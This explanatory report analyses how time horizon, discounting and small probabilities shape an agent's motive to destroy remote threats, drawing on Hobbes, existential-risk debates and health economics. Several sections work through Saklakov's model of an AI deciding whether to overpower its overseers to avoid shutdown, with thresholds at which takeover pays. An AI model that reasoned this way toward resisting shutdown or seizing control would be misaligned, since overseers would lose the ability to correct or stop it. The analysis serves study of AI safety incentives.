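# How time horizon, discounting and tiny probabilities affect an agent's drive to eliminate remote threats

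## Attacking now for fear of later: the question and its basic terms

Precautionary aggression means harming or disabling another party now because it might become a danger later. The agent considering it may be a person, a state or a machine. Its appeal depends partly on how much weight the agent gives the future and how the agent treats very small probabilities. Economists, political scientists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied parts of the problem, often using different names for the same quantity.

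Consider an agent that earns one unit of income every year and has a single neighbour. The neighbour currently has no weapons and no quarrel with the agent, but each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will turn hostile and permanently ruin the agent's income. The agent could eliminate this risk by destroying the neighbour now, at some cost. Should it do so? An agent that cares only about the coming year has almost nothing to gain, since its expected loss is a millionth of one year's income. An agent that cares about the next hundred thousand years faces a nearly one-in-ten chance of ruin in that time, so it will pay more to be rid of the neighbour.

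Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, uses a case of the same form to ask when an artificial agent would rather overpower its human overseers than leave them able to switch it off. The agent receives a steady reward, faces a fixed chance of permanent shutdown at each step, and can end that chance by taking over, at a one-time loss. Saklakov assumes the takeover always succeeds. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step, ten thousand times the danger from the neighbour.

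The study of war has two narrower terms. A preemptive attack is a strike by a side that believes an enemy attack is imminent, as when a general sees bombers fuelling across the border and sends up his own first. A preventive attack is a strike by a side that expects its rival to grow more dangerous, perhaps because the rival's industry or arsenal is expanding, and prefers to fight while the odds are still good. The neighbour in the opening case fits neither description, because it is not about to attack and nobody expects it to be more dangerous next year than it is now. Attacking it would still be precautionary aggression, which requires only a possibility of future danger. A preventive attack is one kind of precautionary aggression, based on a forecast that the rival will grow more dangerous, while a preemptive attack responds to a danger that seems to have arrived already. Almost any party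 could become dangerous one day, so it is hard to say where the precautionary motive stops.

### Hobbes on striking first

Thomas Hobbes makes the classic argument for precautionary aggression in *Leviathan* (1651). Chapter 13 describes people with no government over them. Hobbes starts by assuming they are roughly equal, since even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Nobody is therefore ever quite harmless. Two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to arrive together and take it, perhaps along with the owner's life or liberty, and the successful invader then faces the same danger from the next. Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence" and argues that no protection against it is "so reasonable, as anticipation", by which he means mastering as many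 people as possible, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a threat.

The argument does not require most people to be greedy. Hobbes grants that many would be glad to live "at ease within modest bounds". But some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires, and modest people who only defended themselves could not hold out against them for a "long time". So the modest have to expand as well. This conclusion depends on their wanting to be safe for many years. Someone who wanted only to get through the winter might be content behind a wall.

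Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, diffidence (fear of others), and glory, or the pursuit of reputation. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, trace the list back to Thucydides, who named greed, fear and honour, and analyse it using game theory. Fear differs from the other motives because it can make two parties fight even when neither wants anything the other has. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether such fear could multiply: one side may attack because it fears the other, or because it fears the other's fear, and so on, until two rational players who both understand the situation fight anyway. In his example, an armed householder comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because the other may be about to. This is a preemptive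 problem, but it can grow out of a precautionary one. In Saklakov's model, if the machine would lose nothing by attempting a takeover, a rational overseer who knows this has reason to shut it down first, and no stable peace exists.

Hobbes concedes that the world as a whole was probably never in such a condition, and his evidence is indirect. Travellers arm themselves, householders lock their doors and even their chests, and kings keep forts, guns and spies along their frontiers. Most of these measures are defensive, so they support the claim that people distrust one another more strongly than the claim that they should strike first. Hobbes also does not say how likely an attack must be before striking first is worthwhile, what losses are acceptable, or exactly how far ahead a prudent person should look.

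### Reward, discounting and hazard

In decision theory, the expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000 units of value therefore counts the same as the certain loss of a thousandth of a unit. An agent that maximises expected utility calculates this sum for attacking the neighbour and for leaving it alone, then takes the action with the higher total.

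In most models the agent's income arrives as a reward, r, in each period, and the agent need not value all periods alike. The discount factor, γ, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to a reward one period later relative to the same reward now. (Models of conflict usually write it δ.) A reward k periods away has weight γ^k. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, describes an agent with γ close to zero as short-sighted, while one with γ close to one values future rewards more strongly. A steady reward that starts now and never stops is worth

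r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ),

which is finite as long as γ is below 1.

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future periods that matter to the agent. Each extra nine in γ multiplies it by ten, so the small change from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the horizon from 100 periods to 1,000. A little under two thirds of the total weight falls inside the effective horizon. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* instead defines the effective horizon as a half-life, ln 2/ln(1/γ), the number of periods that contains half the total weight. The table gives both measures, with the chance that the neighbour in the opening case turns hostile within 1/(1 − γ) periods.

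| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) | Half-life | Weight of a reward 100 periods away | Chance of ruin within the effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 periods | 7 periods | 0.00003 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 periods | 69 periods | 0.37 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 periods | 693 periods | 0.90 | 1 in 1,000 |

These figures count periods, so the time they represent depends on how long a period is. An agent with γ = 0.99 looks about a century ahead if a period is a year, and about three months ahead if it is a day.

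The hazard rate, p, is the probability per period that a threat materialises. If p is constant, the agent's chance of surviving t periods is (1 − p)^t. If p is one in a million, the agent has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 periods and about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million. Destroying the neighbour would seldom remove every danger. The background hazard, ε, is the risk that remains in each period from disease, accident or other neighbours. Saklakov's model sets ε to zero after a takeover. This assumption favours attack, because a future is less worth securing if something else may well cut it short.

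*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) distinguishes two meanings of the discount factor γ. It can express the time value of rewards, as an interest rate does, with γ = 0.99 corresponding to interest of about 1 per cent per period. It can also express a hazard, a fixed probability 1 − γ that the whole process ends in any given period for reasons outside the agent's control. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) argues that, on the second reading, discounted problems should not be regarded as infinite, since they end at a random time, after 1/(1 − γ) periods on average. If an agent discounts by γ and also faces a separate hazard p each period, the two combine into a single factor per period, γ(1 − p).

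Whether a low discount factor γ reflects impatience or hazard matters for precautionary aggression, because an agent may be able to attack the source of a hazard but cannot attack its own impatience. If γ is low only because the agent's surroundings are dangerous, making them safe would also lengthen its effective horizon.

### Three meanings of "long horizon"

The effective horizon measures how far into the future outcomes matter to an agent. This report calls that the preference horizon, to distinguish it from the other things people mean by a long horizon. Discounting shortens it gradually. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) also describes the finite-horizon problem, which imposes a sharp cutoff by counting only a fixed number of stages towards the agent's performance. A myopic agent considers only results within a short, fixed period when making choices.

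Planning depth is how far ahead an agent can foresee the results of its actions, regardless of what it values. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) presents a model that separates planning depth from discounting. An investor and a trustee play a game that ends at time 10. All of these agents have a discount factor of 1, so they value the last round as much as the first, but some plan no steps ahead, some two and some seven. Agents that plan seven steps ahead behave almost identically to agents that plan nine, so extra foresight makes little difference once it covers most of the game. Terminology varies between papers. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) uses "planning horizon" to refer to the discount factor, so a "shallow" planner is an impatient one, however far ahead it can foresee.

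In reports on AI progress, "time horizon" usually has a different meaning, which is the length of the tasks that a system can carry out. This gives no information about what the system values. The standard measure is set out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a given system has an even chance of success. It warns that the result measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a system can act on its own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person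 about a working week, and the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Hours of human work are an uneven scale even for ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A chess program has great planning depth and a short preference horizon. It may search many moves ahead and sacrifice its queen for a much later advantage, but it places no value on anything after the game ends, so it has no reason to sabotage an opponent who will be stronger next year. By contrast, a man who plants oaks for his great-grandchildren cares about results a century away but can foresee very few of them. Task length is also distinct from preference horizon. A coding job might take a person a week,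 yet developers may reward a system only for producing a program that passes its tests.

Each of these properties affects precautionary aggression differently. An agent without a long preference horizon has no motive to remove a threat that is decades away. Without planning depth, it may never notice the threat, and if it cannot carry out long tasks, it may be unable to do much about it. Poor foresight is not a reliable safeguard, because a patient agent that cannot tell which of its neighbours will turn hostile might leave them all alone or might decide to disarm them all.

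### Two meanings of "remote"

A threat can be remote because it is far off in time or because it is improbable, and patience affects the two differently. An agent with a discount factor γ of 0.99 gives a certain loss about 1,375 periods away a weight of one in a million. It gives the same weight to a one-in-a-million chance of that loss today, so it should give up equally little to avoid either. If γ rises to 0.999, the distant loss gets about a quarter of its full weight, while the weight of the improbable loss today stays at one in a million.

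The neighbour's threat is improbable in any single period, but the chance recurs, and over a million periods the probability of ruin reaches about 63 per cent. A more patient agent gives weight to more of those periods, so a small recurring hazard matters more to it, even if its attitude to risk is the same.

A separate problem is that a tiny one-off chance of a vast loss can still give a large expected loss. An agent that always acts on expected value may end up with fanaticism, the view that any certain good is worth giving up for even a tiny chance of a large enough one. Very patient agents run into this more easily because the long future they value is itself an enormous stake.

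### Why patience can push either way

The neighbour in the opening case is unusual because it does not trade, cannot help the agent, and has nobody who would avenge it. If it had something to offer, a high discount factor would give more weight to the gains from leaving it in peace as well as to the loss from a future attack. The shadow of the future is the weight that later rounds carry in a present decision, either because the agent is patient or because play may continue. It can restrain an agent that stands to lose years of trade or suffer years of retaliation. But it can also worsen a commitment problem, in which two sides that would both prefer peace may fight because one of them cannot commit to keeping the peace later. A side that looks further ahead has more to fear from a broken promise.

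Whether foresight encourages or discourages attack depends on whether a single attack would end the danger for good, what peace would yield, how the other side and any onlookers would respond, and whether the parties would keep their promises. Hobbes saw that foresight could lead away from war. He ends the chapter in which he recommends anticipation by saying that the fear of death and the hope of a comfortable life incline people to peace, and that through reason they can find terms on which they might agree.

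## What removing a threat is worth to a patient agent

An agent should pay no more to remove a threat than the threat takes away from the value of its future. To find that amount, suppose the agent earns r in every period, starting now, and that after each period the threat ends its income for good with probability p. Without the threat, the income is worth r/(1 − γ). With the threat, the discount factor is in effect γ(1 − p), and the income is worth r/(1 − γ(1 − p)). Removing the threat therefore brings a gain of

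G = r/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)) = rγp / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − p))].

An agent that maximises expected utility should attack if it would lose less than G by attacking. This derivation and the later ones without a named author are original to this report.

When p is much smaller than 1 − γ, the two factors in the denominator are almost equal, and G is close to rp/(1 − γ)², which is income times hazard times the square of the effective horizon. A horizon ten times as long raises the acceptable price a hundredfold, because the agent cares about ten times as many periods in which ruin could come, and ruin would destroy ten times as much of what it values. The prices below are for the neighbour with a one-in-a-million chance of turning hostile each year.

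| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Most the agent should pay, in periods of income | Price as a share of the value of a safe future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00009 | 0.0009% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 9,091 | 9% |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 50% |

If a period is a year, the agent with γ = 0.9 should give up about 47 minutes' income to be rid of the neighbour, and the agent with γ = 0.9999 should give up 99 years' income to be rid of the same neighbour.

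The square law weakens as the horizon approaches 1/p, which here is a million periods. An agent that looks that far ahead already expects ruin within its horizon, so it expects to lose any further periods unless it removes the threat. Beyond that point, G grows roughly in proportion to the horizon.

The last column of the table grows more slowly than the price. It rises by a factor of about ten per step at first and by less later. It applies when attacking would cost the agent a fixed fraction of all its later income, as it might if the victim were a trading partner. To remove the threat, an agent with γ = 0.9999 should accept a one-time loss of 99 periods of income, but not a permanent loss of 2 per cent of its income. These figures assume exponential discounting, and other forms give different prices.

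### Saklakov's model of a machine facing shutdown

Saklakov derives a closely related formula for a machine whose overseers may switch it off. The model is a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states, chooses actions and collects rewards. The machine earns a reward of r per step and faces shutdown with probability p until it "confronts" its overseers, which subtracts C from its reward once and removes the risk permanently. The machine should do this immediately or never, because its situation does not change while it waits and delay only exposes it to more risk.

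The machine's incentive to confront is the value of doing so minus the value of cooperating:

Δ = −C + γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The second term starts from γr instead of r because the machine receives no reward during the step in which it fights. Comparing the two formulas gives Δ = G − r − C, so fighting reduces the machine's gain by one step's reward in addition to C.

That lost turn accounts for one of Saklakov's main results. Even when C is zero, confrontation pays only if the discount factor exceeds a critical value,

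γ* = (1 − √p)/(1 − p),

which is about 0.91 when p is 1 per cent. If the machine could go on earning while it fought, γ* would be zero, because G is positive for any agent that gives the future any weight at all. The threshold marks the patience at which safety becomes worth one turn's pay. The expression simplifies to 1/(1 + √p), which corresponds to an effective horizon of 1 + 1/√p steps. That is 11 steps for a 1 per cent hazard and 1,001 steps for a hazard of one in a million. It also depends on how long a turn lasts. If the same fight took a hundredth of the time, the critical horizon would shrink to about a tenth of its former length in real time.

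Saklakov also calculates a critical cost, the most that the machine should pay to take over. With r set to 1, this is

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, removing the threat is worth 48.75 steps of reward, nearly half of what the machine could expect from a safe future. For γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, it is worth 3.74 steps. The paper works through six cases.

| Discount factor γ | Shutdown risk per step | Cost C | Incentive Δ | Does confrontation pay? |
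|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 1 | +47.8 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50 | −1.3 | No |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3 | +0.74 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5 | −1.26 | No |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | −1.33 | No |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | −0.33 | No |

Saklakov describes the machine as roughly indifferent in the last case, but it would lose a quarter of the 1.33 units it can expect from cooperating if it spent the turn making itself safe. It would rather take this turn's reward and accept an even chance of being switched off.

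*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that disempowering humanity has expected costs as well as benefits for a machine, and that we should not expect a machine to try if the costs are larger. With a 1 per cent shutdown risk, the costs would have to exceed a critical cost, C*, of about 49 steps of reward at γ = 0.99, 908 at γ = 0.999 and 9,900 at γ = 0.9999. The objection is therefore much stronger for impatient machines than for patient ones. Patience also matters for aligned machines, whose goals fit human interests. Saklakov represents alignment as a penalty for harming or disobeying humans that is large enough to keep Δ negative. Any finite penalty fails if the machine is patient enough, so designers would have to take the machine's horizon into account when setting it.

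Saklakov's first proposition is that, for almost all reward functions, a misaligned machine has a positive incentive to take control sooner or later. It rests on theorems about power-seeking, which a later section examines. The results above don't fit this proposition. In four of the six cases, a machine with an ordinary reward function, one under which running is better than being switched off, does better to leave its overseers in charge, because it would lose more by preventing shutdown than it would gain. The proposition needs a condition on patience, which its wording omits. It does hold in the limit, because for any fixed p and C the incentive grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

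### When the overseers can act first

Saklakov then lets the overseers choose too. They can trust the machine or shut it down preemptively, and the machine can cooperate or fight. The paper ranks the payoffs without giving them numbers. If the overseers trust the machine and it cooperates, both sides get high payoffs. If the machine fights overseers who trusted it, it gets the value of a takeover and they suffer a catastrophe. If they shut down a machine that would have cooperated, they lose its services and it gets nothing. If both sides attack, both do badly.

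When Δ is negative, a trusted machine does best by cooperating, and overseers who know this do best by trusting it. Peace is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. When Δ is zero or positive, the overseers expect betrayal and shut the machine down first, and Saklakov concludes that conflict is the only stable outcome. That conclusion holds only if a machine under attack does at least as well by fighting as by submitting to shutdown. Otherwise, no fixed pair of choices is stable, and each side would choose at random, so peace would survive some of the time.

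A more serious problem is that the calculation of Δ treats the shutdown probability p as fixed, but p depends on what the overseers do. If trusting the machine means leaving it running, then p is zero under trust. The machine then gains nothing by removing the threat, so Δ becomes −(r + C), and even the most patient machine should cooperate. Peace fails in the model because a trusted machine still faces the original risk of shutdown. Saklakov observes that expecting an attack would in effect raise p, and later suggests that people could keep p low to avoid provoking a machine, but the game leaves Δ unchanged.

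Real overseers could probably not reduce p to zero, since they cannot bind their successors or rule out mistakes. If a takeover deprives the machine of one step of reward in addition to the lost turn, the square law implies that a machine with γ = 0.99 should tolerate a shutdown risk of up to about 0.02 per cent per step. At γ = 0.999, the horizon is ten times as long and the limit is a hundred times lower, at about 0.0002 per cent.

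The equilibrium result also assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. Saklakov doubts that overseers could know this about a complex machine, because checking the sign of Δ means solving the machine's planning problem, which can be computationally intractable. Overseers who cannot tell whether a machine has a motive to fight may shut down a machine that has none.

### Attacks that may fail

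Saklakov's takeover always succeeds, but few real attacks are certain to. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability s, that failure ruins the attacker, and that the attacker loses nothing else. The agent is then exchanging a future under threat for a chance s of a safe one. This is worthwhile only if the chance of failure, 1 − s, is smaller than G divided by the value of a safe future, which is the figure in the last column of the first table. An agent with γ = 0.9999 should therefore give up 99 periods of income to remove the neighbour, but should not accept more than about a 1 per cent chance of dying in the attempt.

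A more dangerous threat is worth attacking at a lower chance of success. If the threat has a hazard of 1 per cent per period and is the only danger the agent faces, an attack needs about a 50 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile at γ = 0.99, 9 per cent at γ = 0.999 and 1 per cent at γ = 0.9999. The required chance approaches zero as γ approaches 1. The threat will almost certainly destroy the agent eventually if left alone, so even a very small chance of lasting safety looks better than not attacking.

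This recklessness depends on the assumption that success brings permanent safety. Suppose that a background hazard ε remains. When γ is close to 1, success leaves a future worth about r/ε, while doing nothing leaves one worth about r/(p + ε). Attacking pays only if

s > ε/(p + ε).

If the threat and the background are equally dangerous, the attack must have a better-than-even chance of success. The table gives the required chance of success for a threat with p = 0.01.

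| Discount factor γ | No background hazard | Background hazard 0.1% | Background hazard 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50% | 53% | 67% |
| 0.999 | 9% | 17% | 53% |
| 0.9999 | 1% | 10% | 51% |
| Approaching 1 | 0% | 9% | 50% |

Patience makes little difference when the background hazard is large. An agent that faces a 0.1 per cent background hazard and the one-in-a-million neighbour should attack only if it is at least 99.9 per cent sure of success, however patient it is. If the agent would survive a failed attack with damage, it could accept somewhat worse odds, though the failed attack might give the neighbour a new reason to be hostile.

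### How background hazard limits the horizon

Besides affecting the odds, the background hazard lowers the amount the agent should pay for safety, because it shortens the agent's effective horizon to 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), which can never exceed 1/ε. A hazard of 0.1 per cent limits the horizon to 1,000 periods even for a perfectly patient agent. At that hazard, the agent should pay at most 0.25 periods of income to remove the neighbour at γ = 0.999, and 0.82 at γ = 0.9999. The amount never exceeds 1 period of income, whereas without the background hazard it would reach half a million at γ = 0.999999.

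Philosophers have debated the same arithmetic in asking how much humanity should give up to avoid extinction. Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) uses a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk q of extinction. The future is then worth v(1 − q)/q, or four centuries' value if the risk is 20 per cent. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and leaves later risks alone, is worth fv. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely is therefore worth only v, whatever the value of q. A higher q means a greater chance that the action prevents extinction, but also a shorter expected future afterwards, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

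Permanent protection is worth more. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/q. If the risk q is 20 per cent per century, a 10 per cent cut adds five ninths of a century's value v, and a 90 per cent cut adds 45 times v. Removing the risk completely and permanently has infinite value because the model does not discount. In Saklakov's model, the value of takeover likewise grows without limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1, because takeover leaves no background hazard.

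Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies the point to an estimate of the benefits of a 250-billion-dollar biosecurity programme. The original estimate, by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, ignored other ways humanity might end. Thorstad separates biological risk from the rest and calculates what a permanent 1 per cent cut in biological risk would add. For one set of estimates, the programme saves a year of life for 18 to 50 dollars if the total risk is 1 per cent per century, and for 7,100 to 20,000 dollars if it is 20 per cent. Multiplying the risk by 20 thus multiplies the price by about 400, which is the square law again, with the total risk now setting the time horizon. If the cut lasts for just one century, the same rise in total risk increases the price only about twentyfold, from 1,800–5,000 dollars to 35,000–100,000.

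If the victim can rebuild, an attack makes the attacker safe for only a limited time, much as a programme's effects might last only a century. A long horizon adds much less to the value of this temporary safety than it would to the value of permanent safety.

Reducing a threat is worth more if the future is expected to grow richer. In a version of Thorstad's model where the value of each century rises steadily, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth half the value of the present century when the risk is 20 per cent, and 50 times that value when the risk is 0.2 per cent. If every century had the same value, the cut would be worth a tenth of a century in both cases. For an agent whose income rises by the same amount each period, the value of permanently removing a small threat rises roughly with the cube of the effective horizon, so an agent with ten times the horizon would value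 removal about a thousand times as much.

Thorstad concludes that believing the world is very dangerous usually weakens the case for spending heavily against any one danger. He cites Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. If a one-in-six risk applied to every century and an agent shared it, the agent's annual background hazard would be about 0.18 per cent. Even a perfectly patient agent should then give up only about 0.3 years' income to remove the one-in-a-million neighbour.

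The exception is a danger that will soon pass. Thorstad uses the term "time of perils" for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. A later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, values a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk at 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 0.4 if it lasts 20 and 0.1 if it lasts 50. These figures assume that the present risk is 20 per cent and the later risk is 0.1 per cent. The paper compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should spend a great deal on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

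An agent therefore has the strongest motive for precautionary aggression when it believes that eliminating one rival would secure it a long, safe future. An agent could easily believe this, and the belief is hard to check. Thorstad doubts the corresponding belief about humanity, that it will have a long, safe future if it survives the present dangers, partly because new technology created those dangers and future technology will probably be even more powerful.

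An agent may also be unsure how large the background hazard is, and this uncertainty tends to make removing a threat worth more to it. Because the value of the future varies with 1/ε, a small chance of a very low hazard can account for most of the expected value. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that the background hazard is 1 per cent, but allows a 1 per cent chance that it is only one in a million. Without discounting, it should expect about 10,100 periods of income once the threat is gone, nearly all of them from the scenario it considers improbable. Thorstad concedes in an online reply that, on many assumptions, even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils is enough to make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) defends the argument that Thorstad criticises,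 in which the future might hold as many as 10^52 people.

The cap imposed by background hazard therefore holds only if the agent is almost certain that the hazard will persist. Impatience is a firmer limit, since a discount factor of γ = 0.9999 reduces the uncertain agent's expected future from 10,100 periods to about 200.

### Why removing one threat makes the next worth more

A background hazard often consists of other threats that the agent could also attack. Suppose there are two, with hazards p₁ and p₂, and that γ is close to 1. Removing the threat with hazard p₁ lengthens the expected future from 1/(p₁ + p₂) periods to 1/p₂, so it is worth

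r/p₂ − r/(p₁ + p₂) = rp₁ / [p₂(p₁ + p₂)].

Thorstad's biosecurity formula has the same form. If the risk from the threat, p₁, stays at 0.001, removing it is worth about 9 periods of income when the risk from everything else, p₂, is 0.01, 500 when p₂ is 0.001 and 9,091 when p₂ is 0.0001. The value rises because the agent has more to lose when its other risks are smaller.

These rising returns could make a patient agent's behaviour change abruptly. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9999 has ten rivals, each with a 0.1 per cent chance per period of destroying it. Removing the first rival is worth about 11 periods of income. Removing one when only two remain is worth 433, and removing the last is worth 9,091. If each attack costs 100 periods of income, each of the first seven costs more than it brings in on its own. An agent that considered its rivals one at a time would therefore attack none of them,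 while an agent that could plan the whole campaign would attack all ten, gaining about 9,900 periods of income for a cost of 1,000. The agent's behaviour thus depends on how far ahead it plans as well as on how patient it is. The example assumes that the rivals do nothing as others are removed, but the survivors would have good reason to arm themselves or join forces.

Health economists studied the same effect in the 1990s. In *Death, Tetanus, and Aerobics*, Dow, Holmes and colleagues argue that people have more incentive to protect themselves against one cause of death when they are more likely to survive the others. The reason, according to Dow, Philipson and colleagues in *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, is that "an individual cannot die twice". Preventing one disease is of little use to someone who will soon die of another. In *Longevity Complementarities under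 Competing Risks*, Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin (1999) conclude that judging a vaccination or screening programme only by the disease it targets may significantly understate its benefits.

According to Eeckhoudt and Hammitt's *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2001), other mortality risks can substantially reduce what a person will pay for a small improvement in safety, but the reduction is negligible when those risks are small. Chang adds that the effect can reverse, with protection against one cause of death replacing protection against another, if certain conditions on people's preferences and health investments do not hold.

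Threats that impoverish an agent without killing it can produce the opposite pattern. In the simplest example in *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015), two catastrophes are certain to come, and each would halve a society's consumption. Society would give up 33 per cent of its consumption to avert one of them if it were the only catastrophe, and 40 per cent if the other were also coming. The figure rises because the other catastrophe would make people poorer, and poorer people gain more from each unit of consumption they save. Society would give up 60 per cent to avert both, which is less than twice 40. If each costs 35 per cent to avert, society should avert either one but not both.

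The result requires relative risk aversion above 1, meaning that doubling a person's consumption more than halves the value of a little extra. Under that condition, background danger raises the value of removing a threat, and each removal makes the next less valuable. An agent would have reason to stop after dealing with a few rivals if they could only rob it, but if any one of them could destroy it, each success would give it more reason to continue.

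People do not seem to follow the logic of rising returns closely. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks. Humanity must survive all of them, so the survival probabilities multiply, and raising one probability from 4 to 9 per cent does more good than raising another from 40 to 80 per cent. Participants spread their money more evenly than was optimal. Elga accepts that this interaction between risks matters little when every risk is small, as is usual over a single year. Small risks accumulate over a long horizon, so the interaction matters more to a patient agent.

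## How the form of discounting changes the result

The threats in the previous section could strike in any period. Others have a date, as when a rival will finish building a weapon in a particular year. Suppose that a threat will arrive in period D with probability q, and that if it arrives it will end the agent's income for good. Under exponential discounting, removing it beforehand is worth

qγ^D · r/(1 − γ).

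If D is 1,000, the factor γ^D is about 0.00004 for γ = 0.99 and 0.37 for γ = 0.999. Removing a threat that has a 1 per cent chance of arriving at time D is then worth 0.00004 periods of income to the less patient agent and 3.7 to the more patient one, about 85,000 times as much. For a small recurring hazard, the same increase in γ makes removal only about 100 times as valuable.

Exponential discounting weakens an agent's drive to eliminate distant threats far more than its drive to eliminate unlikely ones. With γ = 0.99, every 229 periods of delay reduce the value of eliminating a threat as much as a tenfold fall in its probability. With γ = 0.999, the same reduction takes 2,301 periods.

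Knowing when a threat will arrive also gives the agent a reason to wait. If an attack reduces the agent's reward by the same amount whenever it happens, the agent should attack just before the threat arrives, because later losses weigh less. It should attack immediately only if delay increases the loss by more than (1 − γ)/γ per period, which is about 1 per cent at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 per cent at γ = 0.999. A more patient agent therefore attacks sooner when a rival is slowly growing stronger.

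Other ways of valuing the future give a distant loss very different weights.

| Form of discounting | 10 periods away | 100 periods away | 1,000 periods away | 10,000 periods away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | Practically 0 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| No discounting, fixed end at period 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

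### Fixed and random ends

An agent can value every period equally up to an end date, T, and value nothing after it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that AI researchers sometimes prefer this for tasks of known length because it avoids discounting's bias towards short-term rewards.

For such an agent, removing a recurring hazard p is worth about rpT²/2 when pT is small, because the chance of ruin before the end is about pT and ruin costs half the agent's remaining income on average. This is half the value the square law gives for an effective horizon of the same length, and it falls as the end approaches. Removing the one-in-a-million neighbour is worth half a period's income with 1,000 periods left, but only 0.005 of a period's income with 100 left. An attack that costs a quarter of a period's income is therefore worthwhile with 1,000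 periods left but not with fewer than about 700. An exponential discounter would pay the same amount at any age.

For an agent with a fixed end T, removing a threat with date D is worth qr(T − D) if D is before T and nothing if D is after T. Under exponential discounting, a large enough loss can still matter at a weight of 0.00004, but an agent with a fixed end gives no weight to a loss after T, however large.

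The end may instead come at random, with probability 1 − γ in each period. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) prove in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* that this gives every policy the same expected value as discounting by γ. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about expected totals, should therefore attack in the same cases under either. An agent that dislikes risk in its total income should pay less for an attack when the end is random. It bears the cost for certain but benefits only if it lasts long enough, so attacking lowers its total income if its life is short and raises it if its life is long.

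### Average reward and the limit of patience

Some researchers avoid discounting by judging a policy on its average reward per period over an endless future. A finite one-time loss does not change this average. Removing a threat that has probability q of causing permanent ruin at a fixed date raises the expected average from (1 − q)r to r, where r is the reward per period. An agent that maximises average reward should therefore accept any finite one-time loss to remove such a threat, however distant or unlikely it is. It should not permanently give up more than a fraction q of its reward per period.

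The same criterion makes the agent indifferent to anything temporary. The agent would have no reason to prevent the loss of a million periods' income, even for free, if its income recovered afterwards. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* calls this kind of criterion underselective, because it can fail to distinguish between policies that differ in other ways.

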